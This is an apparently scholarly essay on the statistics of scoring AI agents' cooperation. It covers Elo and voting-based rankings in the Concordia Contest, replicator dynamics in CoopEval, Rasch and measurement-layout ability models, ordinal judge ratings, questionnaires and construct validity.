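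Changes between editions of a benchmark cause a different kind of error, because scores that look comparable may refer to different gaps. An agent that averages 4.4 dollars in CoopEval's Traveler's Dilemma has a normalised score of 0.8. If a new edition allowed prices up to 10 dollars, the same average would score 0.3. A baseline that depends on the models can change when they do, even if the game stays the same. Suppose a new version of a model improves from 0.80 to 0.95 at solving mazes alone but still scores 0.60 with a copy of itself. Its paired score falls from 75 to 63 per cent of its solo score, although it collaborates as successfully as before.

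## Rankings, ratings and inferred abilities

An evaluator without a trustworthy baseline can compare the agents with one another. The result may be a ranking, a chess-style rating, or an estimate of each agent's ability adjusted for task difficulty. These numbers depend less on the units of the raw scores, but they are relative to particular rivals or tasks, so ratios between them rarely mean anything.

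### The Concordia Contest

In the 2024 Concordia Contest, which Smith and colleagues describe, 25 teams submitted agents that had to cooperate with strangers in unfamiliar situations. Every agent ran on Gemma 2, a small and now old language model. The teams supplied only the surrounding program, which might store memories or compare possible actions, so the contest compared programs rather than models.

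The five kinds of scenario were reality show contestants playing social dilemmas, friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, and village elders negotiating an alliance against raiders. In resident mode, the submitted agent controlled most of the characters, and the organisers' own strategies controlled a few. In visitor mode, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the other characters.

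Under the contest's formal rule, a score reflects the share of all agents in a scenario that play cooperatively. Smith and colleagues also describe a more practical procedure, in which a language model awarded each agent points for its own results. They treat these points as a measure of cooperation because they designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for everyone.

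Conditions varied at random between scenarios, which made the raw scores incomparable. One solution was to normalise them against each scenario's lowest and highest possible scores. The average agent then scored 0.426, which doesn't necessarily mean that agents cooperated 43 per cent of the time. Scores also varied widely around this average, from close to 0.9 in one scenario to far lower in others.

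Smith and colleagues also compared the submissions with a baseline they called the "rational agent", and only five scored clearly higher. Their main ranking, however, used Elo ratings, which put 15 submissions above the baseline. At least ten of those 15 may therefore rank above it by chance.

### Elo ratings

Chess organisations use Elo ratings to predict who will win a game. In a cooperation contest, "winning" usually means getting a higher score than another agent on the same task, and the two agents need not have met. The formula follows from one assumption about the odds of winning:

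1. Give each agent a positive strength *s*, and assume that A's odds of beating B are *s*<sub>A</sub>/*s*<sub>B</sub>. If A is three times as strong, it wins three games for every one that it loses.
2. Define an agent's rating as *r* = 400 × log₁₀ *s*. A's odds of beating B are then 10 raised to the power (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)/400.
3. Convert the odds into a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds. This gives A's expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as 0:

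*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r*<sub>B</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>)/400))

With a 100-point lead, A's odds are 10^0.25, or about 1.78, and its chance of winning is 64 per cent. A 200-point lead gives 76 per cent and a 400-point lead gives 91 per cent.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating changes no prediction. Concordia's highest rating was 1588, for an agent called MegaMind, and its lowest was 1412. MegaMind's rating is 1.12 times the lowest, but the ratio would be 1.07 if we added 1,000 to both, and almost 16 if we subtracted 1,400. The gap is 176 points in every case, so the formula still predicts that MegaMind would outscore the lowest-rated agent 73 per cent of the time.

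The number 400 is also a convention, so Elo ratings form an interval scale as long as the model holds. A 200-point gap gives twice the log-odds of a 100-point gap, but not twice the advantage in games won. The higher-rated player is expected to win 76 per cent of games with a 200-point gap and 64 per cent with a 100-point gap, which are 26 and 14 percentage points above an even chance.

A rating doesn't show how much higher one agent scores than another. Suppose A scores 0.51 on every task and B scores 0.50. A wins every comparison, so their ratings move further apart as they attempt more tasks, even though their scores differ by only 0.01.

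### Cycles, copies and changing pools

Elo's assumption about odds implies that rating differences add, as the lengths of two rods do when laid end to end. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A must lead C by 200 and beat it 76 per cent of the time. Researchers can check this prediction, and agents' results often contradict it.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of rock, paper and scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three get the same Elo rating. The ratings predict an even chance in every match, although every result is certain.

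Ratings can also mislead when there is no cycle. In another of Lanctot and colleagues' examples, A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent of the time, and A beats C 90 per cent of the time. Under Elo's assumption, the first two results imply that A should beat C only 57 per cent of the time. If all pairs play equally often, the ratings that best fit all three results put A about 220 points above C, which predicts that A will beat C 78 per cent of the time. Lanctot and colleagues report that if ten copies of B take part, A's lead over C shrinks to 98 points and its predicted win rate against C falls to 63 per cent, even though neither A nor C has changed.

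Copies like these are common in evaluations of AI agents, which often include several versions of one model.

Ratings also depend on which other agents are in the pool. Concordia's five highest-rated submissions played in a final with one another and the baseline agent, and Smith and colleagues calculated new ratings.

| Agent | Elo, first stage | Elo, final |
|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
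| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| Baseline ("rational agent") | 1477 | 1459 |
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1433 |

Ratings average 1500 in each stage, so 1500 represents the average participant in that stage. The winner, taehun_cgcal, had about the same rating in both stages, but its 1561 in the final is the better result because the other finalists were stronger than the average entrant. The six finalists had averaged about 1556 in the first stage.

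MegaMind fell from first of 26 to last of six. Its first-stage rating predicted that it would outscore the baseline 65 per cent of the time, while its rating in the final predicted 46 per cent. It may have coped badly with strong co-players, or it may have been unlucky. Smith and colleagues warn that Elo rankings are sensitive to noise when agents are close together.

### Ranking by vote

Lanctot and colleagues propose a different approach, Voting-as-Evaluation, which treats each task as a voter. Agents are ranked by their scores on each task, and a voting rule combines the rankings. The evaluator needs only the order of the agents within each task, so one task can be scored in dollars and another in minutes.

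In the main example, agents A, B and C compete in five sporting events. The table shows the number of events in which each row's agent beat each column's agent.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 4 | 2 |
| **B** | 1 | – | 2 |
| **C** | 3 | 3 | – |

A and C each won six of their ten comparisons, so they get the same Elo rating. But C beat both of the others in a majority of events, and the following voting rules all put it first:

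- **Copeland's method** gives an agent one point for every rival that it beats on more tasks than it loses, and half a point for every tie. C scores 2, A scores 1 and B scores 0.
- **Ranked pairs** starts with the most one-sided result, which is A's win over B. It then adds the other results in order of their margins, skipping any that would create a cycle. The order is C, A, B.
- **Maximal lotteries** gives each agent a probability of being chosen, so that no other set of probabilities would do better against it on average. C gets a probability of 1 here. In a cycle like rock, paper and scissors, with equal margins, each agent would get one third. To rank everyone, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winner or winners and repeat the process with the remaining agents.

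A Copeland score counts the rivals an agent beat, so C did beat twice as many as A. That ratio depends on the pool of agents, and adding three weak agents would change the scores from 2 and 1 to 5 and 4. Scores from repeated maximal lotteries contain even less information about how much better one agent is than another. The whole number shows the round in which the method removed an agent, and any decimals show the agent's probability in that round. An agent with 16 points was removed one round before an agent with 15, and may have beaten it by only a tiny margin on most tasks.

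These methods avoid arbitrary units by discarding the size of each win. If A scores 0.01 more than B on three tasks and 0.5 less on two, A wins the vote three to two, even if its two losses were complete breakdowns of cooperation. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that the scores they ignore may contain useful information. When scores share a meaningful unit, such as fish caught, discarding them seems wasteful.

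The ranking also depends on the voting rule. Copeland's method always puts an agent first if it beats every rival, but adding near-copies of an agent can change the result. Ranked pairs and maximal lotteries avoid this problem. Lanctot and colleagues prefer maximal lotteries, which also guarantee that if the same agent wins on two separate sets of tasks, it wins on the combined set.

There is some evidence that voting rules can predict game results better than Elo. Lanctot and colleagues ranked nearly 53,000 people who had played Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and betrayals, and then used the rankings to predict the order of players in other Diplomacy games. Copeland's method, a voting rule, made fewer errors than Elo. The advantage was small, and every method misjudged more than eight of the 21 pairs of players in an average game.

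### How far Concordia's rankings agreed

Smith and colleagues state that the same three agents were strongest under every ranking method, but their published rankings from the first stage don't support this. The table gives each agent's position, with "=" for a tie. The last column comes from an experimental method that holds a separate vote for each run of a task instead of averaging the runs first.

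| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | "Ranked pairs" | Run by run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 |
| xaurish_v2v_agent | 7 | 3 | 2= | 6= | 9 |
| Baseline | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 16= |

Only MegaMind is in the top three every time. The eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, ranges from second to thirteenth, while the baseline's rank hardly changes. In the appendix, Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the methods disagree just below first place.

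The column labelled "ranked pairs" may be mislabelled. MegaMind's Copeland score of 25 means that it beat all 25 of its rivals. Ranked pairs always puts such an agent first on its own, but in this column MegaMind ties with super_agent. The column's scores also add up to 325, the number of pairs among 26 agents. Copeland scores must add up to that number because each pair shares one point. The column may therefore show Copeland scores from a different breakdown of the results.

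In the final, the methods agreed on the first three places. They disagreed about MegaMind, which came last on Elo but fourth under each voting rule, ahead of super_agent and the baseline. This can happen if MegaMind beat each of those two on a small majority of tasks but lost to the other three on a large majority. Copeland's method ignores the size of those majorities, whereas Elo counts every win and loss.

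### Three scores for one set of models

Tewolde and colleagues show how the choice of population affects payoff-based scores. In their CoopEval benchmark, the normalised averages described earlier assume that an agent meets all six tested models equally often. A model can therefore raise its score by exploiting weak co-players, even if nobody would keep using those co-players for long.

They therefore calculated a second score using replicator dynamics, a process in which successful models become more common. All six models start with equal shares of the population. At each step, the calculation multiplies each model's share by *e*^(0.1 × payoff), then rescales the shares so they add up to 1. After 1,000 steps, a model's score is the payoff it would get against the population that remains.

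Suppose that half of a population always cooperates in the small Prisoner's Dilemma and half always defects. Cooperators average 1 point and defectors 2. The defectors' share rises to 52.5 per cent after one step and to about 73 per cent after ten. By step 1,000, practically no cooperators are left. A cooperator would now get 0 points and a defector 1, so both scores have fallen even though neither strategy has changed.

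Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't affect the shares, because the rescaling cancels it. Multiplying every payoff by 10 makes the shares change ten times as fast, which can alter the final scores if the population hasn't settled after 1,000 steps.

The third score, called a deviation rating, is based on a hypothetical game in which each user chooses a model. The method looks for an arrangement in which no user would gain by switching to any single model and the loss from switching is as large as possible. The best models are those a user could switch to with the smallest loss. Adding copies of a model leaves the ranking unchanged, which helps when two models behave alike. Tewolde and colleagues report only the resulting ranks, where 1 is best.

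The three scores for the versions of the games with contracts, averaged over all four games, were as follows.

| Model | Average payoff | Payoff after replicator dynamics | Average rank by deviation rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.138 | 0.999 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.055 | 0.979 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.778 | 0.714 | 4.4 |
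| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.557 | 0.798 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.372 | 4.8 |

The top model's average payoff is twice Claude's, but after replicator dynamics it is only 1.25 times as high, and Claude overtakes Qwen. GPT-5.2 ties for first place by deviation rating despite its much lower average payoff. Averaging ranks can also mislead, because it treats the step from first to second as equal to the step from fifth to sixth.

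A single game can produce larger changes. In one example from the Public Goods Game with contracts, Qwen had the second-highest payoff when all models were equally common and the second-lowest once the population had adapted. Averaged over repeated runs, it fell only from first place to third. Tewolde and colleagues observe that Claude was sometimes too generous with contracts, while Qwen and GPT-4o occasionally defected. Qwen's high initial payoff may therefore have depended on generous co-players that later became rarer.

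The mix of models in the population also affects comparisons between mechanisms. Contracts had a clear lead over repetition when the models were equally common, but after replicator dynamics the averages were 0.999 for contracts and 0.992 for repetition. Without any mechanism, replicator dynamics lowered the average from 0.072 to 0.021. An evaluator who expects users to abandon unsuccessful models has reason to prefer the averages after replicator dynamics, but the averages from the equal mix are more relevant to someone whose agent will meet both old and new models.

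### Inferring ability from tasks

The scores discussed so far compare agents with one another. Other models separate an agent's ability from the difficulty of its tasks. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond the high score* that a system that scores 30 per cent in one domain and 80 per cent in another isn't necessarily better at the second, because the tasks there may be easier.

The simplest such model is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who developed it for educational tests. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty *b*, and assumes that

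log-odds of success = θ − *b*

This is Elo's formula with a task in place of the opponent and a different unit. On a task of difficulty 0, an agent with an ability of 1 succeeds 73 per cent of the time and an agent with an ability of 0 succeeds 50 per cent of the time. On a task of difficulty 2, they succeed 27 and 12 per cent of the time. The gap shrinks from 23 to 15 percentage points, but the first agent's odds of success are 2.7 times the second's on both tasks.

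Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any prediction, so the zero point is a convention. Researchers often set the average difficulty to zero, in which case an agent with an ability of 0 has an even chance of succeeding at a task of average difficulty. If they later add easier tasks and reset the average to zero, every agent's ability appears to rise.

Like Elo ratings, Rasch abilities form an interval scale only if the model's assumptions hold. One ability must account for an agent's performance on all the tasks, and for an agent of known ability, success on one task must not change the probability of success on another. The ratio of two agents' odds of success must also be the same on every task, apart from chance variation.

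A single ability score for each model can fit cooperation data badly. For example, if we treat cooperating after a co-player cooperates as an easy test and cooperating after it defects as a hard one, Affonso's results put Claude Opus 4.6 about 4.3 units ahead of LLaMA 3.3 70B on the easy test and 1.8 units behind on the hard one. No single ability for each model can produce both results.

Measurement layouts, which Tešić and colleagues applied to agents from an earlier cooperation contest, model several abilities at once. The researcher first describes what each task demands, such as persuasion or following a convention. For each demand, the layout estimates partial success from the difference between the agent's ability and the demand, often with the same curve as the Rasch model. It then combines these estimates into a predicted score. The researcher uses the agent's actual scores to infer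 its most plausible abilities, with a margin of uncertainty for each.

A Rasch model estimates task difficulties from the results, whereas in a measurement layout the researchers supply the demands of each task. The inferred abilities are then on whatever scale the researchers used. If they rated each task's need for persuasion from 1 to 5 without showing that the steps are equal, the steps on the ability scale may not be equal either.

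A layout also has to predict scores well before the abilities inferred from it deserve much trust. Smith and colleagues tried the method on Concordia's agents, using labels for the skills that each scenario required. It predicted new scores about as well as ordinary linear regression and less well than XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method. For some agents, all three did worse than guessing the agent's average score. Smith and colleagues published ability profiles only for agents whose scores the layout predicted reasonably well. That precaution is sensible, but the interval scale still has little support.

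### What a good fit proves

Even a model that fits well may not show that ability is a quantity. The psychologist Joel Michell has argued that whether an attribute has a quantitative structure is an empirical question, and that psychologists usually assume that it does without testing this. Some people might be more able than others without there being any fact about how much more able they are.

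Michell also noted that the Rasch model seems odd because less predictable behaviour gives a better scale. If agents always succeeded at tasks below their ability and always failed at tasks above it, the results would show only the order of agents and tasks. The model can estimate the distances between them only because the results involve some chance.

Defenders reply that how often an agent succeeds is a fact about the agent, not merely error, and that the rule that odds ratios stay the same across tasks is a risky prediction that data can refute. They also draw on the theory of conjoint measurement, which shows that an attribute can be quantitative even if nobody can lay two examples of it end to end. Very roughly, if raising an agent's ability can always offset raising a task's difficulty, in a consistent enough pattern, both can be measured on interval scales. Probabilities that fit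 the Rasch model follow such a pattern.

I find this reply convincing about probabilities of success, but less so about an underlying disposition. We can replace each ability θ with *e*^θ, do the same for difficulty, and write the chance of success as ability divided by the sum of ability and difficulty. Every prediction stays the same, but abilities of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so steps that were equal no longer are. On the new scale, "twice the ability" now means twice the odds of success on every task. We can't tell from the data which scale shows the true distances between dispositions, because both fit equally well. An evaluator can avoid the dispute by stating that the reported figure is a difference in log-odds or a ratio of odds.

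## Ratings given by judges and questionnaires

The scores discussed so far count things such as moves, points or wins. A conversation often has nothing obvious to count, so evaluators ask a judge (a person or another language model) to rate the transcript. They can also give a questionnaire to people who have worked with an agent. Both methods produce numbers that are easy to average, but usually only the order of the numbers is meaningful.

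### From a transcript to a mark

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) set a pattern that later evaluations follow. Two agents play characters with private goals. In one scenario, a buyer wants to pay $80 for an antique chair and the seller wants $90. After at most 20 turns, a judge reads the transcript and scores each agent on seven dimensions, giving a whole number and a written reason for each.

| Dimensions | Range of marks | What 0 stands for |
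|---|---|---|
| Goal completion, believability, knowledge gained | 0 to 10 | the worst result |
| Relationship, financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | no change |
| Keeping secrets, following social rules | −10 to 0 | the best result |

Not all of these marks measure cooperation. The buyer and seller of the chair can't both fully achieve their goals, so a high mark for goal completion may reflect hard bargaining.

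The overall score is the mean of seven marks, though zero is the lowest mark on some of their scales, the middle on others and the highest on the rest. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) gives the overall range as −25/7 to 45/7, but the ranges that Zhou and colleagues published for the seven dimensions give −30/7 to 40/7. Relabelling one of the −5 to 5 dimensions as 0 to 10 would explain the difference. It would also raise every agent's overall score by about 0.7, even if the agents behaved exactly the same.

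A dimension on which all agents score similarly also has little effect on their ranking, even though it makes up a seventh of the mean. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025), a successor that follows agents over many episodes, reports that most dimensions varied little and focuses on believability and goal completion.

Smith and colleagues similarly used a language model to rate each agent in the Concordia Contest from 1 to 5 on ten traits, including fairness, empathy, aggressiveness and consistency, and to give a brief reason based on the dialogue. Anyone who averages these ratings must first decide which traits count against an agent, as aggressiveness presumably does.

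In the same analysis, the language model wrote short summaries of agents' behaviour. It credited one merchant, Ivy Mossheart, with "strong interpersonal skills and cooperative intent" even though she failed to agree a price for some fruit. A judge can therefore praise an agent's manner even when the negotiation fails. Smith and colleagues report that agents with better trait ratings tended to earn higher returns. However, a language model also awarded those returns, so the two scores may share some of its biases.

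### Unequal steps

Most ratings given by judges are only ordinal. Under the instructions, a 5 is better than a 4, but the step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. For example, a judge might give a 3 to any polite agent and save 5 for extraordinary generosity.

Calling the middle mark "neutral" and numbering it 0 doesn't create a natural zero either, because the judge or whoever wrote the instructions decides what counts as neutral. In the invented example below, agent A helps when asked in all four of its episodes. Agent B volunteers help in three episodes and withholds it in the fourth.

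| Judge's description | Marks from 1 to 5 | Neutral as 0 | Harsher on bad conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| sabotages the group | 1 | −2 | −6 |
| withholds help | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| neutral | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| helps when asked | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| volunteers help | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| **Agent A's average** | **4** | **1** | **1** |
| **Agent B's average** | **4.25** | **1.25** | **0.75** |

All three sets of numbers keep the descriptions in the same order. B's average is 6 per cent higher than A's with the first set, 25 per cent higher with the second, and lower with the third. B's median is higher with all three sets, but the median does not reflect the episode in which B withheld help.

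### False alarms, misses and reversals

Psychologists call marks on a labelled scale Likert ratings, after Rensis Likert. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) surveyed articles that mentioned the term in three leading psychology journals. According to *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching notes, 68 of those articles analysed ordinal data, and all 68 used metric methods, which treat the steps between marks as equal.

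Liddell and Kruschke showed that analyzing ordinal ratings as if they were metric can produce false alarms (finding a difference where none exists), misses (failing to find a real one) and reversals (putting two groups in the wrong order). For one pair of films, metric and ordinal analyses of viewers' ratings strongly supported opposite rankings, and the ordinal model fitted the ratings much better.

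The alternative they recommend is the ordered-probit model. Applied to a judge's marks, it works as follows:

1. Each episode has an unobserved level of cooperativeness. An agent's levels follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
2. The judge has a series of thresholds, τ₁, τ₂ and so on. An episode below τ₁ gets a 1, an episode between τ₁ and τ₂ gets a 2, and so on up to the top mark.
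3. The probability of a mark of *k* or lower is therefore

*P*(mark ≤ *k*) = Φ((τₖ − μ)/σ)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The analyst looks for the means, standard deviations and thresholds that best explain how often each agent received each mark.

Suppose a judge gives marks from 1 to 5, with thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. A hypothetical erratic agent with a mean level of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 2 would get an average mark of 4.23. The table compares it with three steadier agents, each with a standard deviation of 0.5.

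| Steady agent's mean level | Steady agent's average mark | Erratic agent's average mark | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 4.84 | 4.23 | false alarm: the mean levels are equal |
| 4.2 | 4.19 | 4.23 | miss: the levels differ by 0.8 |
| 4.6 | 4.57 | 4.23 | reversal: the erratic agent has the higher level |

The errors arise because the judge can't give more than 5. The erratic agent's best episodes get the same mark as merely good ones, so they can't make up for its worst episodes. Running more episodes would only make the false alarm look more certain.

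### What the ordered-probit model assumes

The statistical model assumes that one underlying quantity explains the marks, that this quantity follows a bell curve, and that the judge applies the same thresholds to every agent. A judge that holds well-known AI models to a higher standard would violate the last assumption. The zero and unit are set by convention, often by fixing two of the thresholds, so the estimated levels form an interval scale at best.

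As with the Rasch model, even the interval scale depends on the assumed distribution, and this affects how to interpret the reversal in the table. The erratic agent gets a 5 slightly more often than the steady agent with a mean level of 4.6 (60 per cent of episodes against 58), but it also gets a 1 or 2 in 11 per cent of episodes, which the steady agent almost never does. An evaluator who worries about breakdowns in cooperation could reasonably prefer the steady agent, which also has the higher average mark. Ranking the agents by average mark is wrong only if the evaluator wants to compare the means of the underlying bell curves.

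The model is no longer hard to use. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) published a tutorial on fitting ordinal models with free software. Another option is a test that uses only the ranks of the marks. According to *Ordinal Models*, such tests underestimate the information in the data, while metric methods overestimate it.

### When averages are good enough

The methodologist Geoff Norman defended the use of averages in 2010, arguing that standard tests on means are robust enough for Likert ratings. These tests often agree with ordinal methods, particularly when few ratings are at the ends of the scale and the agents' ratings have a similar spread.

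An evaluator can also check whether a ranking by averages depends on the numbering by comparing, for each mark, how often the two agents received that mark or a higher one. If one agent did so at least as often as the other for every mark, and more often for at least one, it will have the higher average under any numbering that keeps the marks in order. Agents A and B in the earlier example fail this check because B received a 5 more often, but A received a 3 or higher more often.

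Passing the check establishes only the order of the agents. The size of the gap between their averages, and the ratio of those averages, still depend on the numbers assigned to the marks. Liddell and Kruschke also showed that averaging several ratings for each agent does not remove this problem. Publishing how many times each agent received each mark lets readers run the check themselves.

### Agreement between judges

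Evaluators often defend a judge by showing that its ratings agree with another judge's, or with its own when it rates the same transcripts again. Agreement matters because inconsistent ratings can't measure anything well, but judges can also agree because they make the same mistake.

In the maze experiment described earlier, Davidson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to extract the agreed routes, which a program then compared with the maze. When GPT-4.1 graded 485 conversations three times, the intraclass correlation was about 0.89. This statistic is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between conversations:

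intraclass correlation = (variance between conversations) / (variance between conversations + variance between gradings)

If the first variance is 8 and the second is 1, the result is 8/9, or 0.89. If the same grader scored conversations that differed less, so that the first variance were also 1, the result would fall to 0.5. Davidson and colleagues chose a mixture of successes and failures for this test, so 0.89 may overstate how reliably the grader separates pairs that perform at a similar level.

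With three different models as graders, the correlation was 0.84. At least one grader disagreed with the original verdict on 29 per cent of successes, compared with 5 per cent of failures. Davidson and colleagues inspected GPT-5's conversations by hand and found that the graders had wrongly marked some successes as failures. In another conversation, GPT-5 wrote positions in the form "r1c2", which the program that checked routes did not recognise, so it recorded a failure. Graders that all relied on this program could agree perfectly on a wrong verdict.

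The agreement figures therefore show that GPT-4.1 extracted routes fairly consistently. Repeated grading can't establish whether reaching the end of a maze is a good measure of collaboration, which is a question of construct validity. The figures are also weak evidence about judges of empathy or fairness, since those judges have no correct route to find.

Raters agree less on social judgements. In *SOTOPIA*, several people rated each agent in 200 episodes, and their agreement was 0.503 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4's ratings were a reasonable substitute for human ratings of goal completion, but in episodes between models they correlated with human ratings at only 0.22 for keeping secrets and 0.33 for gaining knowledge.

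A judge's accuracy can also change when developers train agents on its ratings. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) trained agents using GPT-4's ratings and collected human ratings as a check. GPT-4 overestimated these agents' social abilities, so a judge that agrees with human raters before training may still disagree with them afterwards.

### Questionnaires about a partner

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two questionnaires for people who work with AI systems. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale covers how a partner behaved during one task, with statements such as "the agent was dependable". The Teaming Perception Scale has three statements about the team, three about the respondent's own contribution and three about the partner's. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree), and the score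 is the mean rating.

In three separate studies, 94 students played the cooperative card game Hanabi, 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot, and 133 drivers rated Tesla's trip planner. The drivers answered only the first questionnaire because the researchers thought the planner had too little agency to seem like a teammate.

The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying quantities that could explain why people's answers vary together. After they dropped one of the cooperativity scale's 15 statements, one factor was enough for that scale, although the fit was poor for one chatbot. Three factors fitted the teaming scale better than one, but the Hanabi players' answers didn't group the statements quite as the theory predicted.

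The researchers measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when answers to different statements rise and fall together. It averaged 0.93 for the cooperativity scale and 0.88 for the teaming scale, but only 0.55 for the three statements about the respondent's own contribution.

They also tested whether students' ratings on the scales differed between partners that should differ. Each student played Hanabi with a person, with an agent whose rules came from human play, and with an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. The researchers expected people to find the last agent hardest to understand.

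| Partner | Perceived cooperativity | Teaming, all statements | Teaming, own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Rule-based agent | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Learning agent | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

Both overall scores follow the expected order, although the gap in teaming between the person and the rule-based agent could be due to chance. The students learned whether their partner was human before they answered, which may have influenced the small gaps between those two partners. The students' ratings of their own contribution hardly changed, and Attig and colleagues suspect that people tend to see themselves as cooperative whatever happens.

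Ratios between these scores aren't meaningful, because they depend on how the answers are numbered. The person's cooperativity score is 1.7 times the learning agent's. Attig and colleagues also express the answers as percentages of the available range, which is equivalent to numbering them from 0 to 5. On that scale, the person scores 61.5 per cent and the learning agent 28.1 per cent, or 2.2 times as much.

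Both questionnaires measure how people perceive a partner. Cooperativity scores correlated strongly with ratings of the partner's competence (0.74 on average), so they may partly reflect a good overall impression of the partner. Attig and colleagues recommend comparing the scores with task performance and error rates in future studies.

### The Social Value Orientation slider

Another kind of questionnaire asks respondents to divide points instead of rating statements. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) introduced the best-known version, the Social Value Orientation slider, in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*. It has six main questions, each with nine ways to divide points between oneself and a stranger. One question runs from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other to 50 for oneself and 100 for the other. The score is an angle:

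angle = arctan((average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50))

Someone who keeps 80 points on average and gives 80 scores 45 degrees. A score of zero degrees means that the other person receives 50 points on average, because the designers took the options from a circle centred on 50 points. A purely selfish person can score anywhere from about −8 to 8 degrees, because one question gives the chooser 85 points whatever the other person gets.

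Murphy and colleagues present the angle as a continuous measure, whereas earlier tests only sorted people into types. But equal differences in angle can still represent unequal differences in concern for the other person. Suppose a person values the other's points *w* times as much as their own. If they could choose from a full circle of options, *w* would be the tangent of the angle, so 0 degrees would mean no concern for the other and 45 degrees would mean equal concern for both. But 40 degrees would imply 2.3 times as much concern as 20 degrees, not twice as much. This interpretation also assumes that a point is worth the same to both people.

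Researchers have since given the slider to language models. In *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assigned models a value such as altruism or individualism and used the angle to check whether the models' choices matched it. An angle obtained this way measures how well a model adopts an assigned value, not how much it would give without one.

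## Whether a high score reflects cooperation

A score with a sensible zero and unit and a careful judge can still measure something other than cooperation. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for properties that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought it to the study of computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021).

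No single check establishes construct validity, so evaluators gather several kinds of evidence. One is whether the test covers what people mean by the property (content validity). A benchmark made up of Prisoner's Dilemmas tests whether agents resist the temptation to defect, but not whether they divide up work or keep a promise. Another is whether the score agrees with other measures of the same property (convergent validity). If the agents that contribute most to a shared pool are also the ones their partners rate most helpful, the two measures support each other.

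Finally, a score should not closely track measures of other properties (discriminant validity). This is often the hardest requirement for a cooperation score to meet, because skill, obedience and self-interest can all produce cooperative behaviour. For example, three agents might each cooperate in 90 per cent of rounds with a tit-for-tat player, one because it aims to increase its partner's points, one because it was instructed to be nice, and one because tit-for-tat punishes defection. An evaluator can tell them apart by removing the instruction and by changing the partner. The obedient agent may stop cooperating without the instruction, and the selfish agent will start to defect if its partner always cooperates.

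### Ability profiles from the Melting Pot contest

Tešić and colleagues examined whether the most successful agents in the Melting Pot cooperation contest were also the most cooperative. In the contest, 23 teams submitted agents to act with unfamiliar co-players in simulated two-dimensional worlds. The analysis covers 26 entries and 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. The organisers ran 18 entries for 80 episodes per scenario and eight lower-performing ones for 20. An entry's score was the average reward of its agents, normalised against the results of earlier agents.

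The organisers had also labelled each scenario for the presence or absence of 16 social demands, such as reciprocity and forgiveness. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism were present in exactly the same scenarios, so they could not be separated from one another. The same was true of teaching and sanctioning. Tešić and colleagues kept one label from each group, so the ability they call "time pressure" could just as well be called "ostracism".

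They then kept only the demands associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: prosocial newcomers, visitor (being in the minority), time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

To infer abilities from the scores, they used the measurement layout described earlier, in this form:

1. Each entry has seven abilities, one for each demand, and a "base chance". All are between 0 and 1.
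2. In each scenario, every demand supplies one factor. The factor is the matching ability if the demand is present and the base chance if it is absent.
3. The predicted score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the product of the seven factors.
4. The analysis finds the abilities and base chance that best explain the entry's actual scores, averaged over blocks of five episodes.

In symbols, with θ for an ability and ρ for the base chance,

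predicted score = Πⱼ [δⱼθⱼ + (1 − δⱼ)ρ]

where δⱼ is 1 if the scenario has demand *j* and 0 if it does not.

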